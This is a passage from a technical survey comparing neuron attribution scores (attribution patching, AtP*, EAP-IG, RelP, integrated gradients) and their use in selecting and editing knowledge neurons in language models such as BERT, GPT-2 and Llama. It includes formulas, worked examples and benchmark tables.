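| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

A hundred steps worked no better than ten, or than a single gradient, which took about 14 seconds to compute. DeepLIFT's advantage came from a special rule for the later, fully connected layers. Without that rule, its errors were 454.4 and 255.1. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the single gradient's good result, because saturation can make that method perform badly. They had chosen a target before the softmax to avoid saturation, which removed one of the main reasons for taking extra steps.

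### Scores from a single gradient

Direct ablation needs no formula, but it takes one forward pass per neuron for every prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron separately at each token position, which gives 2.7 billion neurons for the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

Gradient times activation replaces all those passes with one forward and one backward pass:

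GAⱼ = h̄ⱼ × ∂F/∂hⱼ

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient at the actual activations gives the same score as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and a single step, provided the program takes the gradient at the end of the step.

Attribution patching uses a contrasting prompt as the baseline instead. It estimates the effect of activation patching, a form of ablation that gives a neuron the activation it has on the contrasting prompt:

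APⱼ = (h′ⱼ − h̄ⱼ) × ∂F/∂hⱼ

Here h′ⱼ is the activation on the contrasting prompt. The sign is the reverse of the usual one because the score predicts the change the patch will cause. Scoring every neuron for one pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the scores over many pairs, so that a neuron's opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel out and make it seem unimportant.

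Researchers use the score to decide which neurons to patch first. Patching a neuron takes one forward pass and shows whether its score was too high. A score that is far too low is a bigger problem, because the neuron never gets patched.

Saturation causes some of these misses. Kramár and colleagues found it mainly in attention, where the softmax that sets the attention weights can level off.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 5%, the estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true effect.

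An improved version, AtP\*, corrects both problems. For attention, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less than two forward passes of compute. This correction doesn't apply to feed-forward neurons because they don't feed directly into the attention softmax.

To reduce errors from cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the neuron's own layer always gives 0, so AtP\* leaves that run out of the average. In a 30-layer model, the other 28 runs give 0.025 each, and the average is (10 + 28 × 0.025)/29, or about 0.37. This is much closer to 0.5, though the formula doesn't guarantee a match this close.

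Kramár and colleagues tested these scores on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching clearly beat patching in random order, patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks. AtP\* also recovered some important neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. The study compared rankings, so it does not show how closely the scores match the sizes of the effects.

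Neurons are scored by their activation rather than their pre-activation because the output is closer to linear in the activation. Weight-times-gradient scores for neuron rows depend on the pre-activation, so the activation function's nonlinearity adds to their error.

Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to check for missed neurons. They patch random subsets of the low-scoring neurons and compare the runs that include a given neuron with those that don't. With enough runs, this gives an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which generally means accounting for how the gradient itself changes.

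### Averaging gradients for connections

Some researchers score connections instead of neurons to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces most of a behaviour. A component can connect to any later one through the residual stream. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to individual connections. It scores the connection from component u to component v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input.

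EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the single gradient with an average. It moves the word vectors in a straight line from the contrasting prompt to the actual prompt and averages the gradient over a few points. For a single neuron, the same calculation is

(h̄ⱼ − h′ⱼ) × average of ∂F/∂hⱼ along the input path

Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG is almost the same as conductance. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the neuron's change in that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change. The results are the same if the activation changes at a constant rate. Otherwise, EAP-IG can fail completeness, as the same calculation did earlier on the small two-neuron network.

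A related variant moves the activations themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives its compute as the number of steps times the number of layers, the same as for the layer path. But the formula in Arora and colleagues' paper shows only one neuron moving, so it has the same ambiguity as the knowledge-neurons formula.

### RelP: one gradient through a simplified network

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's value backwards through a network by fixed rules that aim to keep the total the same at every layer. RelP applies this idea to transformers by changing how the program computes gradients. Arora and colleagues, who developed it at the same time as another group, treat three quantities as constants:

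- the denominator in each normalisation step
- the attention weights
- the factor σ(z) in the activation function SiLU, which is z × σ(z)

These are much the same quantities that Mehri and colleagues held constant in their image models. The simplified network gives the same output on the current prompt, but its gradients are different. The score is

RelPⱼ = (h̄ⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∂F_simplified/∂hⱼ

and takes one backward pass.

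RelP also needs a rule for gated layers, which multiply two numbers together. Suppose the gate is 4, the up projection gives 3 and the constant σ is 0.5, so the activation is 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 1.5 × 4 = 6 for the gate and 2 × 3 = 6 for the up projection. The total is 12, twice the activation, so RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication to bring the total back to 6. With this rule and a baseline of zero, the scores satisfy completeness without any integration.

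However, the simplified network captures only part of an edit's effect. If a neuron works by changing which words an attention layer draws on, RelP's score misses that effect because RelP treats the attention weights as constants. AtP\* recalculates them instead.

| Score | Gradient | Cost for one prompt or pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ablation | None | One forward pass per neuron |
| Gradient times activation | At the actual activations | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
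| Attribution patching | At the actual activations | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| AtP\* | The same, with one layer blocked at a time | About one extra backward pass per layer |
| EAP-IG or conductance with n steps | At n points on the input path | About n forward and backward passes |
| Layer path with n steps | At n points for each layer | n forward and backward passes per layer |
| RelP | At the actual activations, in the simplified network | 1 backward pass, plus a forward pass for each prompt |

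### Comparisons on circuits

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on equal terms. The tasks are picking the right name to complete a sentence, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method ranks the components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones while patching everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. It then measures faithfulness:

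f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the difference between the logits of the two answers, and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the chosen circuit, f is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model and averages the distance between f and 1, so lower numbers are better.

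| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Gemma 2 2B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| The same, with 5 steps | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

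Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is the best method overall, but the benefit of its extra steps varies by model. They made a large difference on Qwen but none on GPT-2. On Llama, a single gradient did slightly better, according to averages that Arora and colleagues calculated. The baseline mattered at least as much there. EAP scored 0.15 with average activations as the baseline and 0.08 with the contrasting prompt. The contrasting prompt did better partly because the benchmark also patches with it.

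Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. The other is that the exact effects of single connections don't predict what happens when many change together, but this doesn't explain why EAP, which also treats each connection separately, scored much better. The smaller number of examples is therefore important. For a fixed amount of computing time, a rough score over many prompts may be more useful than an exact score over a few.

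The benchmark also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit, on which methods are scored by AUROC (0.5 is chance). Attribution patching of components scored 0.30, and integrating over five steps raised this to 0.62. For connections, EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG scored 0.71, and the EAP-IG variant that interpolates activations scored 0.81.

These results are only indirect evidence about neurons, since most of the components are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. The test also disables everything except the chosen parts, whereas editors usually disable the chosen parts themselves, as Eswar and colleagues do in their audit of selectors.

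Arora and colleagues tested individual neurons in both directions, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B as the task. They asked whether neurons give circuits as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given text. Researchers often prefer these features to neurons because they expect the features to be easier to interpret. For each of four sentence patterns, the team scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 other pairs.

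Neuron circuits scored with integrated gradients were somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits, even with activations from before the down projection, which give much smaller circuits than the layer's output. Scoring with RelP eliminated this difference. The model behaved almost normally with about 200 neurons left intact and the rest set to their average activations. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the behaviour. RelP took one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten and did worse in almost every setting.

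This result concerns only the variant of integrated gradients that moves activations. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled version for hidden units, but note that recent benchmarks don't include it. RelP's advantage was also smaller on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where its average for Llama was 0.08, the same as EAP's, even though the reported results used the best of several RelP variants.

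The researchers also used RelP scores to choose neurons to edit. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they selected 257 neurons by RelP score, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For five of the six groups, multiplying the neurons' activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These results are promising, but they aren't due to the score alone, because the researchers chose the neurons partly by reading their descriptions.

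They had to remove 12 neurons by hand because the neurons scored highly on every task and at many positions. Like neuron A in the earlier example, these neurons ranked near the top because the baseline was zero.

### How straight the response is

Extra steps help only if the gradient changes along the path. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured how changing a neuron's activation affects the probability of a correct answer. They sampled neurons at random in nine language models and shifted each activation by amounts from −10 to 10. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In the six models for which they report the share, 88% to 97% of neurons met this standard.

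If the response is exactly linear between the baseline and the actual activation, the gradient is constant between them. Gradient times activation then equals the effect of ablating the neuron, and the extra steps on a one-neuron path are unnecessary. For a baseline of zero, this applies to linear neurons with activations of up to about 2.

A correlation of 0.95 still allows a lot of curvature. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and shifting it by s changes the output by s + 0.3s². Over shifts from −2 to 2, the correlation is about 0.95, so the neuron counts as linear. The gradient at the actual activation is 1, which gives a score of 2 × 1 = 2. Ablating the neuron shifts it by −2, which lowers the output by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The single-gradient score is therefore 2.5 times the actual effect, while integrated gradients on the one-neuron path would give 0.8.

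Random samples may also be unrepresentative, because selectors pick the few neurons that affect a given answer more. Most neurons barely affect it, and a small effect is more likely to look linear.

A response can be linear in each neuron separately without being linear in all of them together. For example, the product h₁h₂ is linear in either factor, but when h₁h₂ = 1, gradient times activation gives each neuron a score of 1 and the layer path gives each 1/2. So Zhao and colleagues' result supports using a single gradient in place of the one-neuron path, but not in place of conductance or the layer path. When they shifted many neurons at once, the relationship weakened as the number of neurons grew. With 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation was still at least 0.7 in the two models they tested.

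Zhao and colleagues also compared several scores with the slopes they had measured. Their own score, the gradient times the sign of the activation, had correlations between 0.81 and 1.00 with those slopes. Integrated gradients had correlations between 0.54 and 0.86, and took 19.3 seconds on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.16 seconds for their score. The comparison of accuracy is not quite fair, because integrated gradients estimates the total effect of moving a neuron from zero to its activation, which is the average slope times the activation. If two neurons both have a slope of 0.1 but have activations of 0.5 and 3, their correct integrated gradients scores are 0.05 and 0.3.

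The factor for the sign is also puzzling, because the ordinary gradient is by definition the slope for small shifts, yet it had a strong negative correlation with the measured slopes in the three BERT models. One possible explanation is that the program moved activations away from zero instead of adding the same amount to each. Moving a negative activation away from zero lowers it, which reverses the sign of the slope. Anyone who uses this score should check which kind of shift their edit makes.

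### When each score is worth its cost

In a small model, it may be practical to ablate every feed-forward neuron. Doing this in BERT-base at a single position on nine prompts takes about 330,000 forward passes. Dai and colleagues' running time suggests that this would take about 35 minutes per fact, compared with 13 seconds for their integrated gradients method. That is reasonable for one fact, but not for thousands of facts or a much larger model.

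For larger searches, the natural first choice is to score neurons with a single gradient and then ablate the top few hundred. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when there are many prompts, because cancellation tends to affect different neurons on different prompts, so averaging reduces its effect. For a single pair of prompts, they recommend AtP\*. RelP takes about as much compute as attribution patching and is worth trying on gated models, where it did better in Arora and colleagues' experiments.

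Integrated gradients is worth the extra passes when the target is saturated, or when any one of several neurons is enough to produce the effect. In the earlier example F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), with both activations at 1, the gradient is zero for both neurons, and ablating either one alone leaves F unchanged. Integrating along the layer path gives both neurons positive scores, which the editor can check by ablating them together.

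Integrated gradients is also better when the scores have to add up, for example when comparing the shares of two groups of neurons in the same layer. Five or ten steps are a sensible start, since Mueller and colleagues used five and Shrikumar and colleagues gained nothing by going from ten to a hundred. A failed completeness check is a reason to use more steps.

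## Selecting and editing neurons that express a fact

In 2021, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to change a language model's answers. For each fact, they looked for a few "knowledge neurons" in the feed-forward layers of BERT-base, then rewrote those neurons' value slots to replace or remove the fact. Other researchers have since questioned how well these edits work and whether the neurons hold knowledge at all, and some have responded by building new methods for selecting neurons.

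### Finding the neurons for "Dublin"

Dai and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so they could test whether it knows a fact by leaving out the answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several prompts that express the fact in different ways, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their dataset, ParaRel, supplied an average of 8.63 templates per relation.
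2. For each prompt, score the feed-forward neurons at the position of the blank, with a baseline of zero, 20 steps and the probability of "Dublin" as the target.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 on more than a certain share of the prompts, initially 70%.

For example, if the highest score on a prompt is 0.10, a neuron needs a score above 0.02 to pass. With nine prompts, a neuron must pass on at least seven to be kept in the last step. For the Dublin fact, the procedure left only neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10.

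Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but this small number results from how they set up the search. For each relation, they moved the 70% cut-off up or down by five percentage points at a time until the average was between two and five. The average therefore doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Step 4 removes neurons that respond to a particular wording, since those should pass the threshold on only some of the prompts. It can't remove a neuron that raises the probability of every capital city, because that neuron would pass it on every prompt. Some neurons of this kind seem to have remained, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. When Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with a neuron's activation as its score, facts with different relations shared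 1.92 neurons, nearly half of the 3.96 selected per fact.

The researchers also collected sentences from the web to see what activates the neurons. The two Dublin neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Over all facts, the average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on sentences chosen only because they contained the subject. But the researchers blanked out the answer in the first group and random words in the second, so some of the difference could come from the kind of word that was missing. Sentences with a blank for another country's capital would have been a better control.

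### Changing and erasing facts in BERT

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. With the neurons chosen by activation, the probability fell by 1.47% when they were set to 0 and by 1.27% when their activations were doubled. These are relative changes, so a fall of 29.03% takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, and the correct answer can still be the model's top prediction.

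To replace an answer, Dai and colleagues first dropped any neuron that belonged to 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. They then changed the value slot of each remaining neuron:

new vᵢ = vᵢ − λ₁e(old) + λ₂e(new)

Here e(old) and e(new) are the word vectors of the old and new answers, and the researchers set λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 8. Suppose the edit changes the answer from "Dublin" to "Oslo" and the neuron's activation is 2. Besides its earlier output, the neuron now adds 16 times the vector for "Oslo" to the residual stream and subtracts twice the vector for "Dublin". BERT uses the same word vectors to compute logits, so this tends to raise the logit of "Oslo".

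The test of this edit covered ten facts from each of the 34 relations. The model's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases. It became the intended answer in 34.4% and a third word in about 14%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

To erase a whole relation, they took the 20 neurons that were selected for the most facts in that relation and set their value slots to zero. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct words a lower probability.

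| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 to 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 to 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 to 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 to 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 to 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 to 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 to 140 (+141.2%) | 138.0 to 151.9 (+10.1%) |

"Erased" is a strong word for these changes. For citizenship, one divided by the perplexity, which is a kind of average probability for the correct word, fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. For occupation, it was below 0.05% even before the edit, so there was little to erase.

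The experiments also lacked some important controls. The suppression test compared integrated gradients only with activation, which picks many neurons that are active on almost any input. It did not include random neurons or neurons chosen by gradient times activation. Dai and colleagues also don't describe holding back any paraphrases for testing, so the neurons may have been tested on the same prompts used to select them.

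Random neurons were also a weak baseline for the update test. A vector added to a value slot has no effect while the neuron is inactive, and a random neuron may well be inactive at the blank. Most knowledge neurons were in the top layers, close to the output, and the researchers don't mention matching the random neurons by layer. A fairer control would have used equally active neurons from the same layers. The erasure test had no comparison group, so we don't know what zeroing 20 other value slots would have done.

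Dai and colleagues presented the edits as a proof of concept. They noted that they had tested only single-word answers to fill-in-the-blank prompts and had hardly explored how knowledge neurons interact.

### The comparison with ROME

The method did much worse on GPT-2 XL, a larger, left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compared it on that model with their own method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

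ROME used a different method to find where to edit. Meng and colleagues added noise to the word vectors of a fact's subject, which usually made the model lose the answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a large effect at the subject's last token, so ROME edits one of those layers.

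Let k be the list of neuron activations in that layer and W its second weight matrix, so that the layer's output is Wk. ROME takes the activations k\* that the subject typically produces and uses optimisation to find an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights to

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how strongly neurons tend to be active together on ordinary text. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the formula keeps the change to other outputs as small as possible.

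Neuron i's value slot is column i of W, so it changes by Λ times the i-th entry of C⁻¹k\*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, C is the identity matrix and k\* = (2, 1). The first value slot then changes by 2/5 of the required difference v\* − Wk\*, and the second by 1/5. Since the neurons' activations are 2 and 1, they add 4/5 and 1/5 of the difference, which sum to the full difference. ROME thus spreads the edit over all the neurons in a layer, while Dai and colleagues edit only about four.

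The test used 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Meng and colleagues checked this on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked whether the old answer stayed more probable for similar subjects for which it was correct.

| | Success on the original prompt | Success on paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected | Overall score |
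|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the false answer by only 6.5 percentage points, from 22.2% to 28.7%. Performance on similar subjects fell by almost as much, 5.2 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the method could not make effective edits.

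The comparison doesn't show how much of this failure is due to integrated gradients, because ROME differs in where it edits, how many value slots it changes, and what vector it writes. ROME optimises that vector for each fact instead of using a fixed multiple of a word vector. Running ROME's optimisation on only the neurons that integrated gradients selects would separate the effect of the selection from that of the edit, but this test wasn't included. The comparison does show that the complete procedure, which Dai and colleagues developed on BERT, worked poorly on GPT-2 XL.

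### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested whether the procedure finds anything specific to facts. They ran it on BERT with sentences in which a determiner must agree with a noun, such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. Their target was the probability of the correct determiner.

The procedure found neurons for grammatical number as readily as for facts. Across 283 determiner-noun pairs, it identified one neuron in layer 9 in every pair with "these" or "those". It identified a neuron in layer 10 in 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Silencing the layer 9 neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "every".

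Like the fact neurons, the grammar neurons were in the top layers. Selecting two to five neurons required an average sharing cut-off between 62% and 78% for six grammatical patterns, and between 52% and 81% for six factual relations. Niu and colleagues also compared the full patterns of scores across prompts, using a measure that is 1 if all the score patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are all at right angles. The values for grammar and facts were again in the same range.

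They argue that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. One piece of evidence is that silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to follow how often words occur together rather than the exact grammatical rule.

The edits were also too weak to change most answers. In the most affected set of sentences, silencing the neurons reduced the share in which BERT preferred the correct determiner from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another team's evaluation, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

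ROME's edits were reliable, but they didn't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After an edit that made a lawyer the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in only one direction.

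Some of these findings don't count against the selection method. It scores neurons by their effect on a token's probability, so it should find grammar neurons when the target is a grammatical choice. Finding them doesn't rule out neurons that are specific to a fact, but it does mean that we can't tell from a high score whether a neuron holds a fact, a grammatical pattern or a tendency to use certain words together. The failed edits matter more to someone editing a model, however we define knowledge, because users will ask about the same fact in many ways.

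Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, raises a similar objection based on an experiment on the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. He had identified 27 neurons there with general roles, such as pushing the prediction towards common words like "the" and "and". He then scored the layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 for each. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the group of 27, against 0.18 expected by chance, and eight of these neurons came up on 16 to 19 of the prompts. If the top-scoring neurons stored particular facts, different neurons should have come up for different facts.

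Silencing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found in BERT. Balogh concludes that the neurons steer the prediction and the facts arrive from earlier positions through attention. The result is odd because a positive score should mean that a neuron supports the answer. The ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores, or the neurons may have different effects together than alone. Balogh tested only one layer of a small model, at the end of the network, whereas ROME works best in the middle layers. He leaves open whether the objection applies to BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no neurons.

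### A defence: neurons for each question

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, defend a weaker version of the original claim about knowledge neurons. They accept that Niu and colleagues found real limits, but object that critics either leave the causes unexplored or abandon the idea altogether. They think neurons are still a useful unit because they are easy to test and edit, and that the mistake was to assume that every wording of a fact relies on the same neurons.

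To test that assumption, they found the neurons for each paraphrase separately and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for more than one paraphrase / neurons found for any paraphrase

If three paraphrases give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 6}, the sets contain six distinct neurons. Two of them, 1 and 4, appear more than once, so the consistency is 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods, which included Dai and colleagues' version of integrated gradients. The figure was 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B.

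The percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores are low both above and below it. With Dai and colleagues' method on Llama 3, even the facts above the threshold had an average consistency of only 0.16. For those facts, about five out of six neurons were identified for just one paraphrase.

Erasing facts from Llama 3 showed why this matters. For inconsistent facts, zeroing the neurons found for one wording had almost no effect on other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings helped, but badly damaged the model. Chen, Cao and colleagues therefore ranked neurons by

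β₁ × (average score over paraphrases) − β₂ × (standard deviation of the scores)

where β₁ and β₂ are constants. With both set to 1, a neuron that scores 0.3 on each of three paraphrases gets 0.3. A neuron that scores 0.9 on one and 0 on the other two has the same average, but gets −0.12.

| Neurons zeroed, for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
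|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, consistent scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

The new selector kept most of the benefit on other wordings and avoided most of the damage. But about two-thirds of the edits still failed on the original wording, and no choice of neurons improved that rate much. The table also leaves out the most natural comparison, a set containing only the neurons that most paraphrases have in common. Dai and colleagues already select neurons this way, but neither of the first two rows uses such a set.

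To study how the model comes to use different neurons for different wordings, the researchers also weakened the strongest attention scores on a prompt. This lowered the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons, but those of randomly chosen neurons and of the neurons for other paraphrases changed little. The researchers conclude that attention selects which neurons take part in an answer.

This defence explains why edits fail to carry over from one wording to another, but it also narrows the disagreement, because a neuron tied to a question rather than a fact is similar to what Niu and colleagues call a token expression pattern.

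### Removing neurons that many questions share

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, address the kind of neuron that Balogh found, which scores highly on almost every prompt. Their method, Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), also handles answers longer than one word by turning each question into a multiple-choice one, so the model only has to produce a letter. They shuffle the options so that the same answer doesn't always have the same letter.

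They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B. Because its layers are gated, they moved only the up-projection factor of each activation from 0 to its actual value, in 16 steps. They added up the scores over three prompt templates and kept the neurons above 0.2 times the highest score. They then multiplied each neuron's score by a factor that is small if the neuron passes on many other questions:

log[number of questions / (number of questions on which the neuron passes + 1)]

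One of their datasets has 552 questions. A neuron that passes on five of them gets a factor of log(552/6), or about 4.5, while a neuron that passes on 137 gets log(552/138), or about 1.4. If both have the same attribution score on a question, the first neuron's final score is more than three times the second's.

The method takes the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each question and removes any that are selected for more than 30% of all questions. This left between 11 and 17 neurons per question on average, depending on the subject or language. The value slots of the removed neurons favoured tokens such as "and", punctuation marks, the names of months, and the letters "B" and "C". A neuron that favours "B" helps the model answer a question whose correct option is B, so integrated gradients correctly credits it, but the neuron is useless for editing the knowledge behind that answer.

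To test the selection, the researchers doubled or silenced the activations of the neurons chosen for a question, then divided the change in the probability of its correct answer by the change for unrelated questions. They did this for school subjects such as biology and for facts in six languages.

| Selector | Languages, silenced | Languages, doubled | Subjects, silenced | Subjects, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
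| QRNCA | 36.0 | 41.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| QRNCA without removing common neurons | 8.5 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge neurons, adapted to multiple choice | 1.8 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

On school subjects, knowledge neurons affected unrelated questions as much as the intended ones, and QRNCA did clearly better. Part of the gain is expected, because QRNCA penalises neurons that matter to other questions and the test measures the effect on other questions. The ratio of intended to unrelated effects can also mislead, since a tiny effect on unrelated questions makes it very large even if the intended effect is modest.

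The researchers also counted how often an edit changed the model's answer from correct to incorrect or the reverse. On school subjects, doubling QRNCA's neurons changed 12.6% of answers in this way and silencing them changed 18.2%, compared with 1.4% and 3.8% for knowledge neurons. The gap was smaller on the language questions, where doubling changed 16.6% of answers for QRNCA's neurons and 14.3% for knowledge neurons, and silencing changed 24.8% and 16.0%. Random neurons changed at most 0.3% of answers in any test. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but turning a correct answer into an incorrect one is much easier than making the model give a particular new answer.

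### Carrying an edited fact into multi-step questions

Even an edit that works on every paraphrase may not change the model's answers about what follows from the fact. If we edit a model to name a new head of government, it may still give the old leader's party when asked which party the country's leader belongs to. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) argue that such edits fail because the model combines facts using additional components that aren't involved in recalling a single fact. In an example they traced in GPT-2 Large, most of these components were in the middle and later layers.

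The MCircKE method chooses which components to train using EAP-IG, which scores connections by averaging gradients between two prompts. For example, one prompt might be a multi-step question about who is head of state of the football manager Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the other the same question about the footballer Lionel Messi. The method averages gradients at five points and keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores, 4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large.

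It then trains only the weight matrices in this circuit to produce the new fact. Each matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts a correction made of two much smaller matrices:

new W = W + (α/r)BA

r is the rank of the correction, set to 32, and α is a scaling constant, set to 8. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the correction has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. MCircKE can select individual attention heads, but it can only select a layer's feed-forward neurons all together.

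Zhao, He and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 false facts, each with questions that take two to four steps to answer. They compared it with LoRA on the full model, with ROME, and with CaKE, which trains the model on extra multi-step examples built from the edited fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for multi-step questions and then for the edited fact itself.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) |
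|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the full model | 24.1 / 48.9 | 25.6 / 52.9 | 9.8 / 47.6 |
| ROME | 15.0 / 53.0 | 12.5 / 61.5 | 23.2 / 52.5 |
| CaKE | 35.0 / 71.7 | 40.5 / 76.7 | 56.3 / 85.3 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 / 64.9 | 49.0 / 73.9 | 59.3 / 85.2 |

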